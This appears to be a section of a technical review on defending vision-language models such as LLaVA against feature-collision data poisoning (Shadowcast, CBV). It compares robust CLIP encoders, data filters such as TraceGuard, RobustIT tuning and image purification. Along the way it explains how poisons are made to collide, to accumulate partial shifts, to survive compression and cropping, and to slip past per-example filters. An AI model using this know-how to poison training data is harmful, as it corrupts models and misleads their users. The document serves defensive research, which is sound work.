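Suppose the base and the target are 20 apart in each encoder's features, a distance chosen only for illustration. Ordinary CLIP's features can move 30, which is enough to cover the distance if the attacker can steer them the right way. FARE's can move at most 16, so the poison stays at least 4 from its target, or at least 14 if the lower figure of 6 is right. Similar concepts, such as two politicians in dark suits, might be only 12 apart, and then the cautious figure of 16 would not rule out a collision.

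The argument depends on the perturbation budget as well as the distance. Shadowcast's poisons used 8/255, twice the budget in the table, which an attacker can divide into two steps of 4/255. If neither step can move the features by more than $M$, both together can move them by at most $2M$. With $M = 6$ that is 12, still short of 20, but with $M = 16$ it is 32 and the argument no longer excludes a collision. The limit of $M$ may also not hold for the second step, which starts from an already altered image, because Schlarmann and colleagues measured only perturbations of clean images. If it does hold for every step, covering a distance $D$ takes at least $D/M$ steps, so halving $M$ doubles the smallest change that could produce a collision. A robust encoder would therefore make the poison easier to see by forcing the attacker to alter the image more.

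None of these figures is a guarantee. They are averages over images, and an attacker can look for the images whose features move most. They also depend on how long the attack runs. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA with ordinary CLIP produce a chosen sentence at 2/255, they succeeded in 59.3 percent of cases with 500 steps and in every case with 10,000.

Another limitation is that the distances are measured on the class token, whereas LLaVA uses tokens from the second-last layer. The last layer computes the class token from all the tokens of that layer, so if an image can't match its target's class token, it can't exactly match all of those earlier tokens either. It could still nearly match them, because the last layer could magnify small differences.

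### Collisions on a robust classifier

Five years before Shadowcast, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to produce collisions on a robust network in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They ran the same optimization a poisoner would, but they did so to study what networks learn and did not train anything on the resulting images.

They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and took its features $R(x)$ from the second-last layer. They trained one copy in the ordinary way and another adversarially, both on a version of ImageNet that sorts animals into nine groups such as dogs, birds and fish. They found nearly the same results on the full ImageNet. Adversarial training limited the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 3 (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes), with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under attack with the same limit, the robust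 copy still classified 81.9 percent of test images correctly, compared with 4.7 percent for the ordinary copy.

They then picked a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$ at random and changed the source to imitate the target's features:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

On the ordinary network, the optimized image had nearly the same features as the target but still tended to look almost identical to the source. On the robust network, it came to resemble the target in its main contents, though the details differed. This happened with different source images and when the optimization began from random noise. It also happened with targets from classes outside the training data, so the network had apparently not just memorized what its nine groups look like.

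To see how much change a match requires, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the optimization with a limit $r$ on the length of the perturbation and recorded the remaining distance as a fraction of the length of the target's feature vector:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \frac{\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2} .$$

In the ordinary network, the image's features came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source. In the robust network, they did not come close until the limit was much larger than 3. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that two images may need similar content to have similar features in a robust network. Adversarial training directly enforces only a weaker property, stability around each training image.

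The result can be compared with a poison by converting the poison's limit per color value into a perturbation length. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for ResNet-50, has 150,528 color values. Changing all of them by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 3.0, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives 12.2. A Shadowcast poison in an image of this size could therefore be four times as long as the perturbations used in training. A collision that needs a length much greater than 3 favors the defense, but a poison limited to 8/255 might still achieve it.

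Some of the results suggest that even failed attempts would leave visible traces. When the limit was so tight that the features matched poorly, the altered image still showed recognizable parts of the target. In another test, Engstrom and colleagues increased a single feature value instead of matching all of them. This added recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, when they used the robust network, but with the ordinary network the images mostly looked meaningless or hardly changed.

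A likely explanation is that ordinary training lets a network use faint patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice. An attacker can change those patterns without changing the visible content. During adversarial training, the inner attack keeps changing these patterns, so they stop being reliable and the network has to use larger structures. An attacker who wants to change the features must then change those structures, which people also see.

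Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye, and they tested an animal classifier, which is very different from CLIP. Their experiment is still the most direct demonstration that adversarial training can stop a collision from being both close in feature space and invisible in the image.

### The same test on robust CLIP encoders

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ran a similar test on CLIP encoders they had fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA at 4/255. They started from a gray image with faint noise and optimized it for 500 steps to make its features point in the same direction as a photograph's. Most of their results come from ConvNeXt-B, which is a convolutional encoder, unlike the one in LLaVA.

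Ordinary CLIP produced a noise pattern, even though the pattern's CLIP features had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the photograph's. The robust encoders produced recognizable pictures with the right subjects, colors and layout, and some small details such as text. It is surprising that ConvNeXt-B preserves so much of an image in only 640 numbers. Other random starting points led to much the same content, slightly shifted or mirrored.

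Croce and colleagues then used 100 photographs to test how images made with one encoder scored on others. The noise patterns from ordinary CLIP scored 0.34 on the FARE encoder, 0.64 on the TeCoA encoder and 0.07 on DINO, an encoder trained without text. The pictures from the FARE encoder scored 0.96 on TeCoA, 0.70 on ordinary CLIP and 0.43 on DINO. A match on ordinary CLIP therefore seems to depend largely on quirks of that encoder. This is encouraging for a developer who switches to FARE while attackers keep making poisons with the public CLIP encoder.

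The perturbations in this test could have a length of up to 100, about eight times the maximum for a poison bounded at 8/255. The test therefore shows what a successful match looks like on a robust encoder, but gives little evidence about whether a match is possible within a small budget.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that question, because the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the same limit as for the poisons. The task was to detect sexually explicit images. The encoder gave each picture the label of the most similar of 1,500 reference images, which were labeled safe, explicit or in between. The attack took 200 steps to move the picture's features toward those of 16 images from the opposite class. The table shows the percentage of pictures that received the opposite label before and after the attack.

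| Encoder | Safe images labeled explicit: before, after | Explicit images labeled safe: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.0, 89.2 | 0.2, 89.0 |
| FARE | 7.2, 34.2 | 1.2, 18.6 |
| TeCoA | 16.8, 32.4 | 9.8, 8.2 |
| LipSim | 12.8, 58.4 | 5.6, 61.6 |

The robust encoders prevented most of the errors, but with FARE the attack still moved between a fifth and a third of the pictures into the class the attacker wanted. This is easier than a collision, because the altered picture only has to be closer to some image of that class than to any image of its own, and it can be far from both. Still, the experiment shows that when an encoder is trained at 4/255, an attacker at 8/255 can move a picture's features a good deal in a chosen direction.

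LipSim is in the table because it is the only encoder there with a proven limit on how far its features can move. The distance between its features for two images can't exceed the distance between their pixels. For sufficiently small perturbations, this turns the triangle inequality into a guarantee. At 8/255 the limit was evidently too loose to matter, since LipSim resisted the attack less well than FARE. It also classified unaltered images less accurately.

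### What people see

If the second half of the argument is right, a robust encoder should represent two images as similar roughly when people see them as similar. Croce and colleagues tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two images looks more like a third. With the ViT-L/14 encoder that LLaVA uses, ordinary CLIP matched the human choice in 81.7 percent of cases, FARE in 87.2 percent and TeCoA in 89.1 percent. The other CLIP encoders they tested also improved. The improvement is unusual because adversarial training tends to make a network worse at ordinary tasks.

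They then attacked the reference image at 4/255. Agreement fell to zero for ordinary CLIP but only to 65.4 percent for FARE and 74.9 percent for TeCoA. The robust encoders did much worse on BAPPS, which compares small image patches with different distortions. There, the attack reduced FARE's agreement with people from 73.2 percent to 14.2 percent. An attacker could apparently still reverse most judgments that depended on subtle differences, which is a reason for caution about concepts that differ in small details, such as two dashboard lights.

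Agreement about natural images doesn't show how an image will look after someone has optimized it to match another. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this with human subjects in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. To make one for a neural network, they started with random noise and adjusted it for 24,000 steps until the activations at a chosen stage of the network matched those for a photograph. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images matched each other, and the network assigned it to the same class as the photograph.

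About 20 participants in each experiment saw such images for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. They recognized metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks at close to chance, and many of these metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognizable. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit came from searching for harmful perturbations.

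But in every network that Feather and colleagues tested, metamers from the late stages of robust networks were still harder to recognize than photographs. They add that asking people to choose among 16 categories overstates how well they recognize the images, since they can often guess correctly even when an image is badly distorted. A robust network must therefore still be insensitive to some differences that are obvious to people. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant, so a developer can't assume that the encoder with the best robustness score will make a collision easiest to see.

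These failures are less worrying for the defense than they may seem, because a reviewer who found something like static above a description of Joe Biden would probably discard it. The dangerous case is an image that still looks like a normal photograph of Biden but has Trump's features in the encoder. Feather and colleagues started from noise in their main experiments, so they did not search for such images there. However, they also tested two modified networks against small perturbations that make one image's features match another's. The two networks resisted these about equally well, although people recognized the metamers of one much more easily. An encoder's resistance to hidden collisions is therefore partly separate from how natural its metamers look, and a developer would have to test for both.

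### What visibility would change

An attacker might respond to a robust encoder by raising the perturbation budget until a photograph of Biden takes on the features of a photograph of Trump. If the results for ResNet-50 and CLIP carry over, the altered picture will look somewhat like Trump, while the text still names Biden. The poison is then an ordinary mislabeled example, which a reviewer could spot. Software that checks whether images match their descriptions could perhaps spot it too.

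Making the poison visible helps only if someone reviews the training data. A model that trains on the mislabeled pair can learn the same error as before, since the features and the text are the same. An attacker who expects no review doesn't need feature collision and can submit unaltered photographs of Trump with Biden's name. A robust encoder could therefore help a developer who already checks the training data and worries about what the checks would miss. If a developer trains on unreviewed data from the web, it would prevent subtle feature-collision attacks but not the use of plainly mislabeled photographs.

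## The case that robustness at inference does not secure training

Researchers usually call an encoder robust if small perturbations rarely change a trained model's predictions. Blocking a poison requires more, because training adds up many small effects. An attacker can push the features of a hundred images in the same direction, so a shift too small to change a trained model's prediction might still change what a model learns.

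### Many poisons that each go part of the way

A one-dimensional example shows when partial shifts are enough. The features lie on a line, with the base concept (Biden) at 0 and the target concept (Trump) at 1. Each poison looks like Biden and is paired with a text about Biden, but its features lie a fraction α of the way to Trump, with α = 1 for a perfect collision. The model gives an image with features $x$ the score $wx$ and answers "Trump" if the score is above 1/2. Before tuning, $w = 1$ and the model identifies both concepts correctly.

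Suppose the tuning data contain $n$ poisons, whose texts call for a score of 0, and $m$ correctly described pictures of Trump, which call for a score of 1. Ordinary pictures of Biden score 0 whatever $w$ is, so they have no influence. Least-squares training minimizes

$$n(\alpha w)^2 + m(w - 1)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad w = \frac{m}{m + n\alpha^2} .$$

A clean picture of Trump scores $w$, so the answer flips to "Biden" when $n\alpha^2 > m$. At half the distance, the attacker needs more than four poisons for every correct picture of Trump.

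If there are no correct pictures of Trump, $m$ is zero and training eventually drives $w$ to zero for any α above zero. The number of poisons then affects only the speed. Each training step on a poison multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\alpha^2$, where η is the step size, so the flip takes about $\ln 2 / (\eta\alpha^2)$ such steps. Speed matters in practice because Xu and colleagues tuned LLaVA for a single pass in batches of 128, which is fewer than 30 weight updates.

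In both cases the number of poisons grows with $1/\alpha^2$:

| Shift α | Poisons per correct picture of the target (more than) | Poisons that replace 50 full collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 556 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5,000 |

The previous section's estimates for FARE, with base and target 20 apart, correspond to an α between 0.3 and 0.8 at 4/255. At 0.8, the robust encoder would hinder the attacker only slightly. At 0.3, the poisons would make up about 14 percent of a tuning set like Shadowcast's, which would be hard to hide from a developer.

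The straight-line assumption favors the attacker, because the model can't fit a poison at α without also changing its answer at 1. Suppose instead that the model answers "Biden" below a cutoff and "Trump" above it, and that the cutoff starts at 1/2 and can move anywhere. Poisons below 1/2 already get the answer "Biden", so they don't move the cutoff. Poisons above 1/2 push the cutoff past α, but correctly labeled pictures of Trump keep it below 1. A model that fits all its data then gets Trump right, however many partial poisons there are. Without those pictures, the cutoff could stop just above α or go past 1. A large language model can learn a sharp cutoff, but a few dozen updates may not be enough.

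In the dog-and-fish experiment, a single poison succeeded despite 900 correctly labeled fish pictures. The experiment shows how close to the target a poison may have to come when the data include the target's class. Shafahi and colleagues ran their optimization until the poison was within 3 units of the target in feature space or the steps ran out. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images.

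When features have more than one dimension, poisons can also surround the target. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* proves that every linear classifier that fits the poisons will give the target their label if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of theirs, so no single poison has to be close to the target. The paper also gives an example in which the target's two nearest neighbors are poisons but the classifier still gets the target right, because both lie on the same side of the target. Surrounding a target takes a lot of computation when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that optimizing five poisons against 18 networks took about 17 hours on a graphics processor.

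A robust encoder limits this strategy too. Let the poisons start from base images $b_j$, let no perturbation move the features by more than $M$, and let $c_j$ be the weights of the average. If the average hits the target exactly, then

$$\Big\| F(x_t) - \sum_j c_j F(b_j) \Big\| \le M ,$$

because the average of several shifts is never longer than the longest of them. The target must therefore lie within $M$ of some mixture of the base images. A mixture can be closer than any single base image, since averaging evens out differences in pose and background, so the attacker gains something by combining poisons. But if even the best mixture is farther away than $M$, adding more poisons from the same base images can't guarantee success.

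Shadowcast's transfer tests suggest that poisoning works on an ordinary encoder even when the poisoned images' features shift only part of the way toward the target. Poisons made with another model's encoder presumably produced only partial shifts in LLaVA's, and in most tests using more poisons made up for this. The partial shifts are an inference, since nobody reported the feature distances.

How far a perturbation can move a picture's features also depends on what the picture shows. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) perturbed images to help classifiers instead of fooling them. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, helpful perturbations of up to 8/255 raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 84.08 to 96.92 percent, correcting about four-fifths of its mistakes. Robust networks evidently can still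 respond strongly to small changes. But perturbing the same misclassified pictures toward other labels worked less often, perhaps because a picture of a cat contains evidence for "cat" even when the network misclassifies it. A photograph of Biden contains much less evidence for Trump, so a poisoner probably faces the harder task.

### Visible differences that a robust network ignores

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, including some that matter to people. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of a handwritten-digit classifier that first turns every pixel white if it is above half brightness and black otherwise. This makes the classifier very robust, because nearly all pixels in these images are already close to black or white, and a moderate change rarely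 pushes one across the threshold. But an attacker can add gray strokes just below the threshold that make a person read a 1 as a 4. The first step turns those strokes black, so the altered image becomes identical to the original.

In an encoder, that would be a perfect feature collision. A poisoner could start from a picture of the target and change its appearance until people take it for the base concept, without changing its features. If the target were Trump and the base concept Biden, the picture would look like Biden and be paired with the accurate text "Biden", so a reviewer looking for traces of Trump would find none, but its features would still be Trump's.

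Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit on changes allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range, at least 70 percent of raters agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the automatic images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

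Robust classifiers tended to keep the original label even when people thought it had changed. On automatically generated images that raters judged to have a new label, an undefended network agreed with the raters 51 percent of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed only 16 percent of the time. Another network was proven to keep at least 87 percent accuracy under any change of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12 percent of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that the right label stays the same within the perturbation budget. Across a series of networks, agreement with people fell as the perturbation budget used in training grew.

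The comparison with undefended networks is less settled than it appears from these numbers. In the 2019 experiment, on digits with a few heavily altered pixels, the undefended network agreed with people 54 percent of the time and the adversarially trained network 56 percent. In 2020 the undefended network was a ResNet-18, and it agreed with people 80 percent of the time on images of the same kind. Some of the apparent harm from adversarial training may therefore be due to the choice of undefended network.

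There is good reason to doubt the objection for robust CLIP encoders, because they train on much smaller changes. A change of 0.4 is 102/255, and these encoders train at 8/255 or less. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on photographs in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain and 25/255 reliably fooled human labelers on CIFAR-10. Both are larger than the changes these encoders train on. Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear in natural images once networks become robust to larger changes. On MNIST, though, the invariance extended beyond the training budget, and a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above.

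Tramèr and colleagues also supply the best reply. Their results apply only to a classifier's final decision, and they point out that Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite effect in internal features. Two images can get the same label with quite different features, and a feature-collision poison needs the features to match. The reply is incomplete, because people in Feather and colleagues' study often failed to recognize images whose features matched a photograph's in the late stages of a robust network. Such a network must be discarding something that people see. None of these studies used that gap to turn a picture of one concept into a natural-looking picture of another, as a poisoner would have to do.

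### Changes that the pixel limit leaves out

Adversarial training needs a definition of a small change, and robust CLIP encoders use a limit on how far each pixel value can move from the original. An attacker can use other changes that people overlook, such as shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel, which can alter many values by far more than 8/255.

No easy choice of distance solves this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance under which every image is closer to images of its own class than to any others is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since a program could use that distance to label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbor. In their example of how ordinary distances fail, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

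The CBV attack uses this freedom by redrawing part of a picture with a diffusion model. Guo and colleagues argue that redrawing is also harder to notice, because in their comparison the bounded perturbations of earlier attacks, including Shadowcast, left visible noise in plain backgrounds.

A robust encoder might still hinder CBV. CBV steers the drawing with ordinary CLIP's features, and an attacker would have to use the robust encoder's features instead. When Engstrom and colleagues matched features on a robust classifier with no limit on the changes, the picture came to look like the target. This may not hold for a diffusion model, which searches among natural-looking pictures rather than pixel by pixel, but if it does, the redrawn region would show the target too. CBV also depends on a trigger, a faint fixed pattern that the attacker adds to pictures at inference to shift CLIP's features.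 An encoder trained against faint patterns should weaken the trigger's effect.

Some attacks don't need to fool the encoder. In the appendix to *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues suggest placing the target in plain view where it seems innocent, such as an airplane in the sky behind a frog. To make a face recognizer mistake Bob for Alice, they propose adding Bob to group photographs that include Alice. The equivalent for Shadowcast would be a picture of Biden and Trump on one stage, with a text that mentions only Biden. The text would be accurate but incomplete, and a robust encoder would represent both men accurately. However, the picture's features would be only partly Trump's, so the arithmetic of partial shifts applies, and a careful reviewer may find it odd that the caption ignores one of the two men.

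The faint overlays of the target image used by Shafahi and colleagues fall between hidden and open changes. An overlay at 30 percent opacity can change a pixel value by up to 76 steps. The researchers found this hard to notice in many CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels, but 50 percent was noticeable. A second face at 30 percent would presumably stand out more in a full-size photograph of a politician.

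### Encoders that keep training

The defense works best with a frozen encoder. Some developers train the encoder along with the rest of the model, and the encoder could then lose its robustness while training on the poisoned data.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested how long robustness lasts in small image classifiers. They divided a robust network into 17 blocks and retrained it on ordinary images, first only the block nearest the output and then more and more of them. Retraining the last block did no harm, but robustness dropped suddenly as they included further blocks. They also adapted a network that was robust on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

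| Training on the new task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| All layers, almost unrestricted | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| All layers, with a penalty for changing the features | 79.35% | 17.61% |

Nearly unrestricted training gave the best accuracy on ordinary images but destroyed robustness. The penalty in the last row keeps the features of each clean image close to those the robust network originally gave it. It preserved robustness and still improved on the frozen network's accuracy, so a developer who wants to train the encoder has a fairly easy precaution to try.

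The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that robust pretrained networks seem to produce more robust models after fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible because the survey compares these networks with ordinary pretrained ones, which have hardly any robustness to transfer. It is unclear how much robustness would remain after fine-tuning a vision-language model. The small classifiers were trained for 20,000 steps, half of them with every layer adjustable, and a short tuning run like Shadowcast's would change an encoder much less.

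Further adversarial training during tuning might prevent the loss. Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, found that it made their model more robust to inference-time attacks than the encoder alone did. Malik and colleagues, starting from a robust encoder, also measured gains of 1.9 points on a captioning score and 4.3 percent in question-answering accuracy. But their training adjusted the connector and the language model, so their result is weak evidence about an encoder that keeps changing. Poisoning adds a complication because, as *Poison Frogs!* points out, training on a poison resembles adversarial training. In both cases the model learns to give an altered picture of the base concept the base's label. The network becomes more robust to such pictures, but with poisoning it also misclassifies the target as a side effect.

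Adversarial tuning on top of an ordinary encoder could therefore create poisons of its own. The inner attack moves an image's features toward those of another concept, and training then associates the original description with the moved features. This may partly explain why both groups saw such training fail with ordinary CLIP. A robust encoder keeps the perturbed features closer to the originals, so they conflict less with the description. But if the tuning data already contain a partial poison, adversarial tuning would also associate the poison's text with the surrounding features, some of which are closer to the target. None of these experiments included poisoned data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

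Training the encoder also makes the attack harder. The *Poison Frogs!* experiments showed that retraining every layer can move a single poison's features back among those of its own class. When about 50 poisons from varied base images did succeed, training had pulled the target's features over to the base class along with theirs, which does not happen on a frozen network. If a robust encoder loses its robustness during tuning, an attacker could tune a copy on similar data and design poisons for the tuned copy. Those poisons would begin to collide with the target only late in the victim's training run, if at all, so they would have less time to work.

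### The doubts of Shadowcast's makers

Xu and colleagues were concerned that adversarial training would require more computation and reduce performance. They also doubted that the method, which comes from image classification, would fit the losses and architectures of vision-language models. They had the same three reservations about filtering the data.

The concerns about fit and computation apply mainly to adversarial training of the whole model, as is done with classifiers. A classifier's developer can search for the perturbation that most reduces the score of the correct label, but a vision-language model writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and every step of the search must pass through billions of parameters. FARE avoids both problems by training only the image encoder. A developer who installs a finished robust encoder and then tunes the model as usual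 needs no extra computation for adversarial training.

Some questions of fit remain. FARE's loss leaves out the patch tokens that LLaVA reads, and for a model with a different encoder, someone has to train a robust version of that encoder. Swapping the encoder could also hurt performance, as full retraining could, because an encoder that discards faint patterns may discard useful detail with them.

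## The case for filtering the data or changing the tuning instead

A developer who worries about the drawbacks of a robust encoder can keep the ordinary one and either remove the poisons before tuning or change the tuning so that the model learns less from them. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, assume that developers can't alter the encoder in practice, so their method, RobustIT, changes only the tuning. Li and colleagues, who published a filter called TraceGuard in September 2026, work on the data for a different reason. They argue that an attacker can disguise whatever a detector measures in a single example, but that the combined effect the poisons must have on the model is harder to hide. This argument applies to every kind of poison, since all of them have to influence training, whereas a robust encoder resists only small pixel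 changes.

### Why most filters pass these poisons

Common filters evaluate each image-text pair separately. CLIPScore compares the CLIP features of the image and the text and discards the worst matches. VDC uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between the image and the text. Detect-CLIP measures how densely other examples surround each one in feature space.

Shadowcast poisons are hard to detect with a filter that scores how well each image matches its text. If the perturbation doesn't fool the filter's encoder, the pair scores well because it is a photograph of Biden with a text about Biden. If the perturbation does fool the encoder, the image has Trump's features while the text is still about Biden, so the score should drop. Li and colleagues did find a shift toward mismatch, but a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean pairs caught only 2 percent of the poisons.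 This is probably because most of a long description, such as a man in a suit at a lectern, fits either politician, and ordinary data contain many pairs that match much worse.

Li and colleagues applied each defense to Shadowcast and then tuned a model. The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point change from an undefended model, on which the attack succeeded about 97 percent of the time.

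| Defense | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed | Change in attack success | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0% | 5.18% | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| VDC | 14% | 23.41% | −0.17 | +1.67 |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 4.97% | +0.50 | +0.83 |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.39% | −97.00 | −18.83 |
| RobustIT | None (not a filter) | None | −89.50 | −13.67 |

Detect-CLIP removed half the poisons without weakening the attack, presumably because the remaining half were enough. Against MP-Nav, the version of the attack with better-chosen concepts and images, CLIPScore and VDC found no poisons, Detect-CLIP found 10 percent, and TraceGuard again found all of them.

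### How TraceGuard finds them

TraceGuard is based on an analysis of how training examples add up. Take one linear layer of the model, and let $h_i$ be the input that example $i$ gives it and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss at its output. The example's gradient for the layer's weights is $g_i = \delta_i h_i^\top$, and the gradients of two examples overlap by

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle \, \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle .$$

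Two poisons reinforce each other when they have similar features and push the output in the same direction. Shadowcast's poisons should meet both conditions, since the images all imitate Trump and the texts all name Biden. An attacker who varied the poisons enough to avoid this similarity would also weaken their joint effect.

TraceGuard can't compute these gradients, because it runs before training and nobody has told it which examples are poisons. It uses a frozen CLIP model to find each example's ten nearest neighbors, once by image and once by text, and checks whether the two sets fit together. One of its six measures, called support, is

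$$S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j) \rangle ,$$

where $N_x(i)$ contains the $k = 10$ examples with the most similar images and $e_y$ gives the features of a text. The value is low when the example's text differs from the texts that accompany similar pictures.

The most useful measure for Shadowcast was neighbor disagreement. Let $P_x$ hold the weights for moving from each example to its image neighbors, and $P_y$ those for moving to its text neighbors. The disagreement for example $i$ is the length of row $i$ of $P_x P_y - P_y P_x$. It is zero if moving by image and then by text leads to the same examples as moving in the opposite order. A poison's image neighbors may be examples of Trump and its text neighbors examples of Biden, so the order of the moves changes where they lead. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean pairs, this measure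 alone caught 90 percent of the poisons. When Li and colleagues weakened the attack while keeping the number of poisons fixed, the poisons looked more like clean data.

The other measures compare neighbors in further ways, count how often a phrase recurs, and test whether deleting a phrase makes a text more like those of neighboring images. TraceGuard combines the six into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top tenth. It then tries removing different fractions $p$ of the data and picks the one that maximizes

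$$p \,(c - 2) ,$$

where $c$ is the average count among the examples to be removed minus the average among the rest. If removing 5 percent gives a difference of 4, the score is 0.10. If removing 20 percent gives only 2.3, the score is 0.06, so TraceGuard prefers the smaller cut. As a last step, it looks for an uncommon phrase that many of the suspicious examples share, such as a name, and may remove every example that contains it instead.

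### What the loss in clean performance means

Clean accuracy fell from 90.2 percent without any defense to 72.0 percent with TraceGuard, evidently because the filter removed poisons that had been raising the score. Li and colleagues tested the effects of removing poisons and clean data separately. Accuracy was 69.5 percent when they removed only the poisons and kept every clean pair, but 93.0 percent when they instead removed as many random clean pairs as TraceGuard had discarded. Each poison is a picture of the base concept with an accurate text, so perhaps the model learned something from the poisons that helps on the test.

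Xu and colleagues found almost no difference between poisoned and cleanly tuned models on GQA and VizWiz, so the effect probably depends on the test. Each control also used only one training run. Even so, the controls suggest that any defense that neutralizes the poisons, including a robust encoder, might lose these points, so a fair comparison would start from a model tuned on clean data.

### RobustIT

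Despite its name, RobustIT doesn't use a robust encoder. Xun and colleagues keep an ordinary CLIP encoder frozen and add two restrictions to the tuning of the other parts. The first is a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{tuning}} + \alpha \Big( \|H(x) - H(A_v(x))\|_2^2 + \|E(t) - E(A_t(t))\|_2^2 \Big) .$$

$H$ is the connector and $E$ the text-embedding layer. $A_v$ changes an image's colors or mirrors it, and $A_t$ drops words or replaces them with synonyms. The penalty is small when these changes have little effect on the outputs. Xun and colleagues designed the penalty against backdoors, in which a fixed trigger pattern makes the model give the attacker's answer. Slight alterations tend to disable a trigger but preserve the meaning of a picture or sentence. The second restriction keeps a running average of how strongly each visual feature channel responds and switches off the strongest half.

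Without a defense, the VL-Trojan backdoor attack succeeded in 81.9 percent of cases. The penalty alone reduced this to 3.3 percent, the switching-off alone to 8.0 percent, and both together to 0.6 percent. The captions got no worse overall, and training took 14 percent longer. All seven attacks in the study used triggers.

It is less clear why RobustIT works against Shadowcast, which has no trigger. It may simply limit how much the model learns from the tuning data, poisoned or not. In Li and colleagues' tests, RobustIT lowered clean performance on MP-Nav by 36.8 points, about twice as much as removing all the poisons did. On VL-Trojan, clean performance fell by 92.4 points, which contrasts sharply with Xun and colleagues' results. But on Shadowcast, RobustIT lowered clean performance less than removing the poisons did, so a general failure to learn can't be the whole explanation there.

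### Compressing, cropping and purifying the images

A developer could also try to damage the perturbations before the model learns from them. Xu and colleagues compressed every training image as a JPEG, and Shadowcast still worked in three of its four tasks. It worked in all four when they randomly resized and cropped the images during training. Attackers who expect such processing can include it when they optimize the poison, using a differentiable approximation of JPEG if they expect compression. Doing so made the attack stronger against cropping and, in most cases, against compression.

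Purification makes larger changes to the image. DiffPure, a widely used method, adds random noise and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\, x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t)}\, \eta ,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the perturbed image, η is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise increases. Enough noise drowns out the perturbation, but too much also destroys details that the diffusion model then has to invent. In DiffCAP, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, choose the amount separately for each image. They add noise in steps until the encoder's features barely change from one step to the next, then denoise.

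Fu and colleagues argue that purification defends better against unfamiliar attacks than adversarially trained encoders such as FARE do. Their experiments cover inference-time attacks, where purification slows down every query. A developer would have to purify each training image only once.

No published test of purification on Shadowcast seems to exist. In related work, Miao and colleagues report that their protective perturbations for private photographs survive a range of ordinary image processing. To achieve this, they optimized the perturbations under random blur, noise, resizing, cropping and occlusion, and a poisoner could do the same. But processing or purification might disrupt a feature collision more easily, because the collision has to reach a particular target, while their perturbations only have to push features away from the originals.

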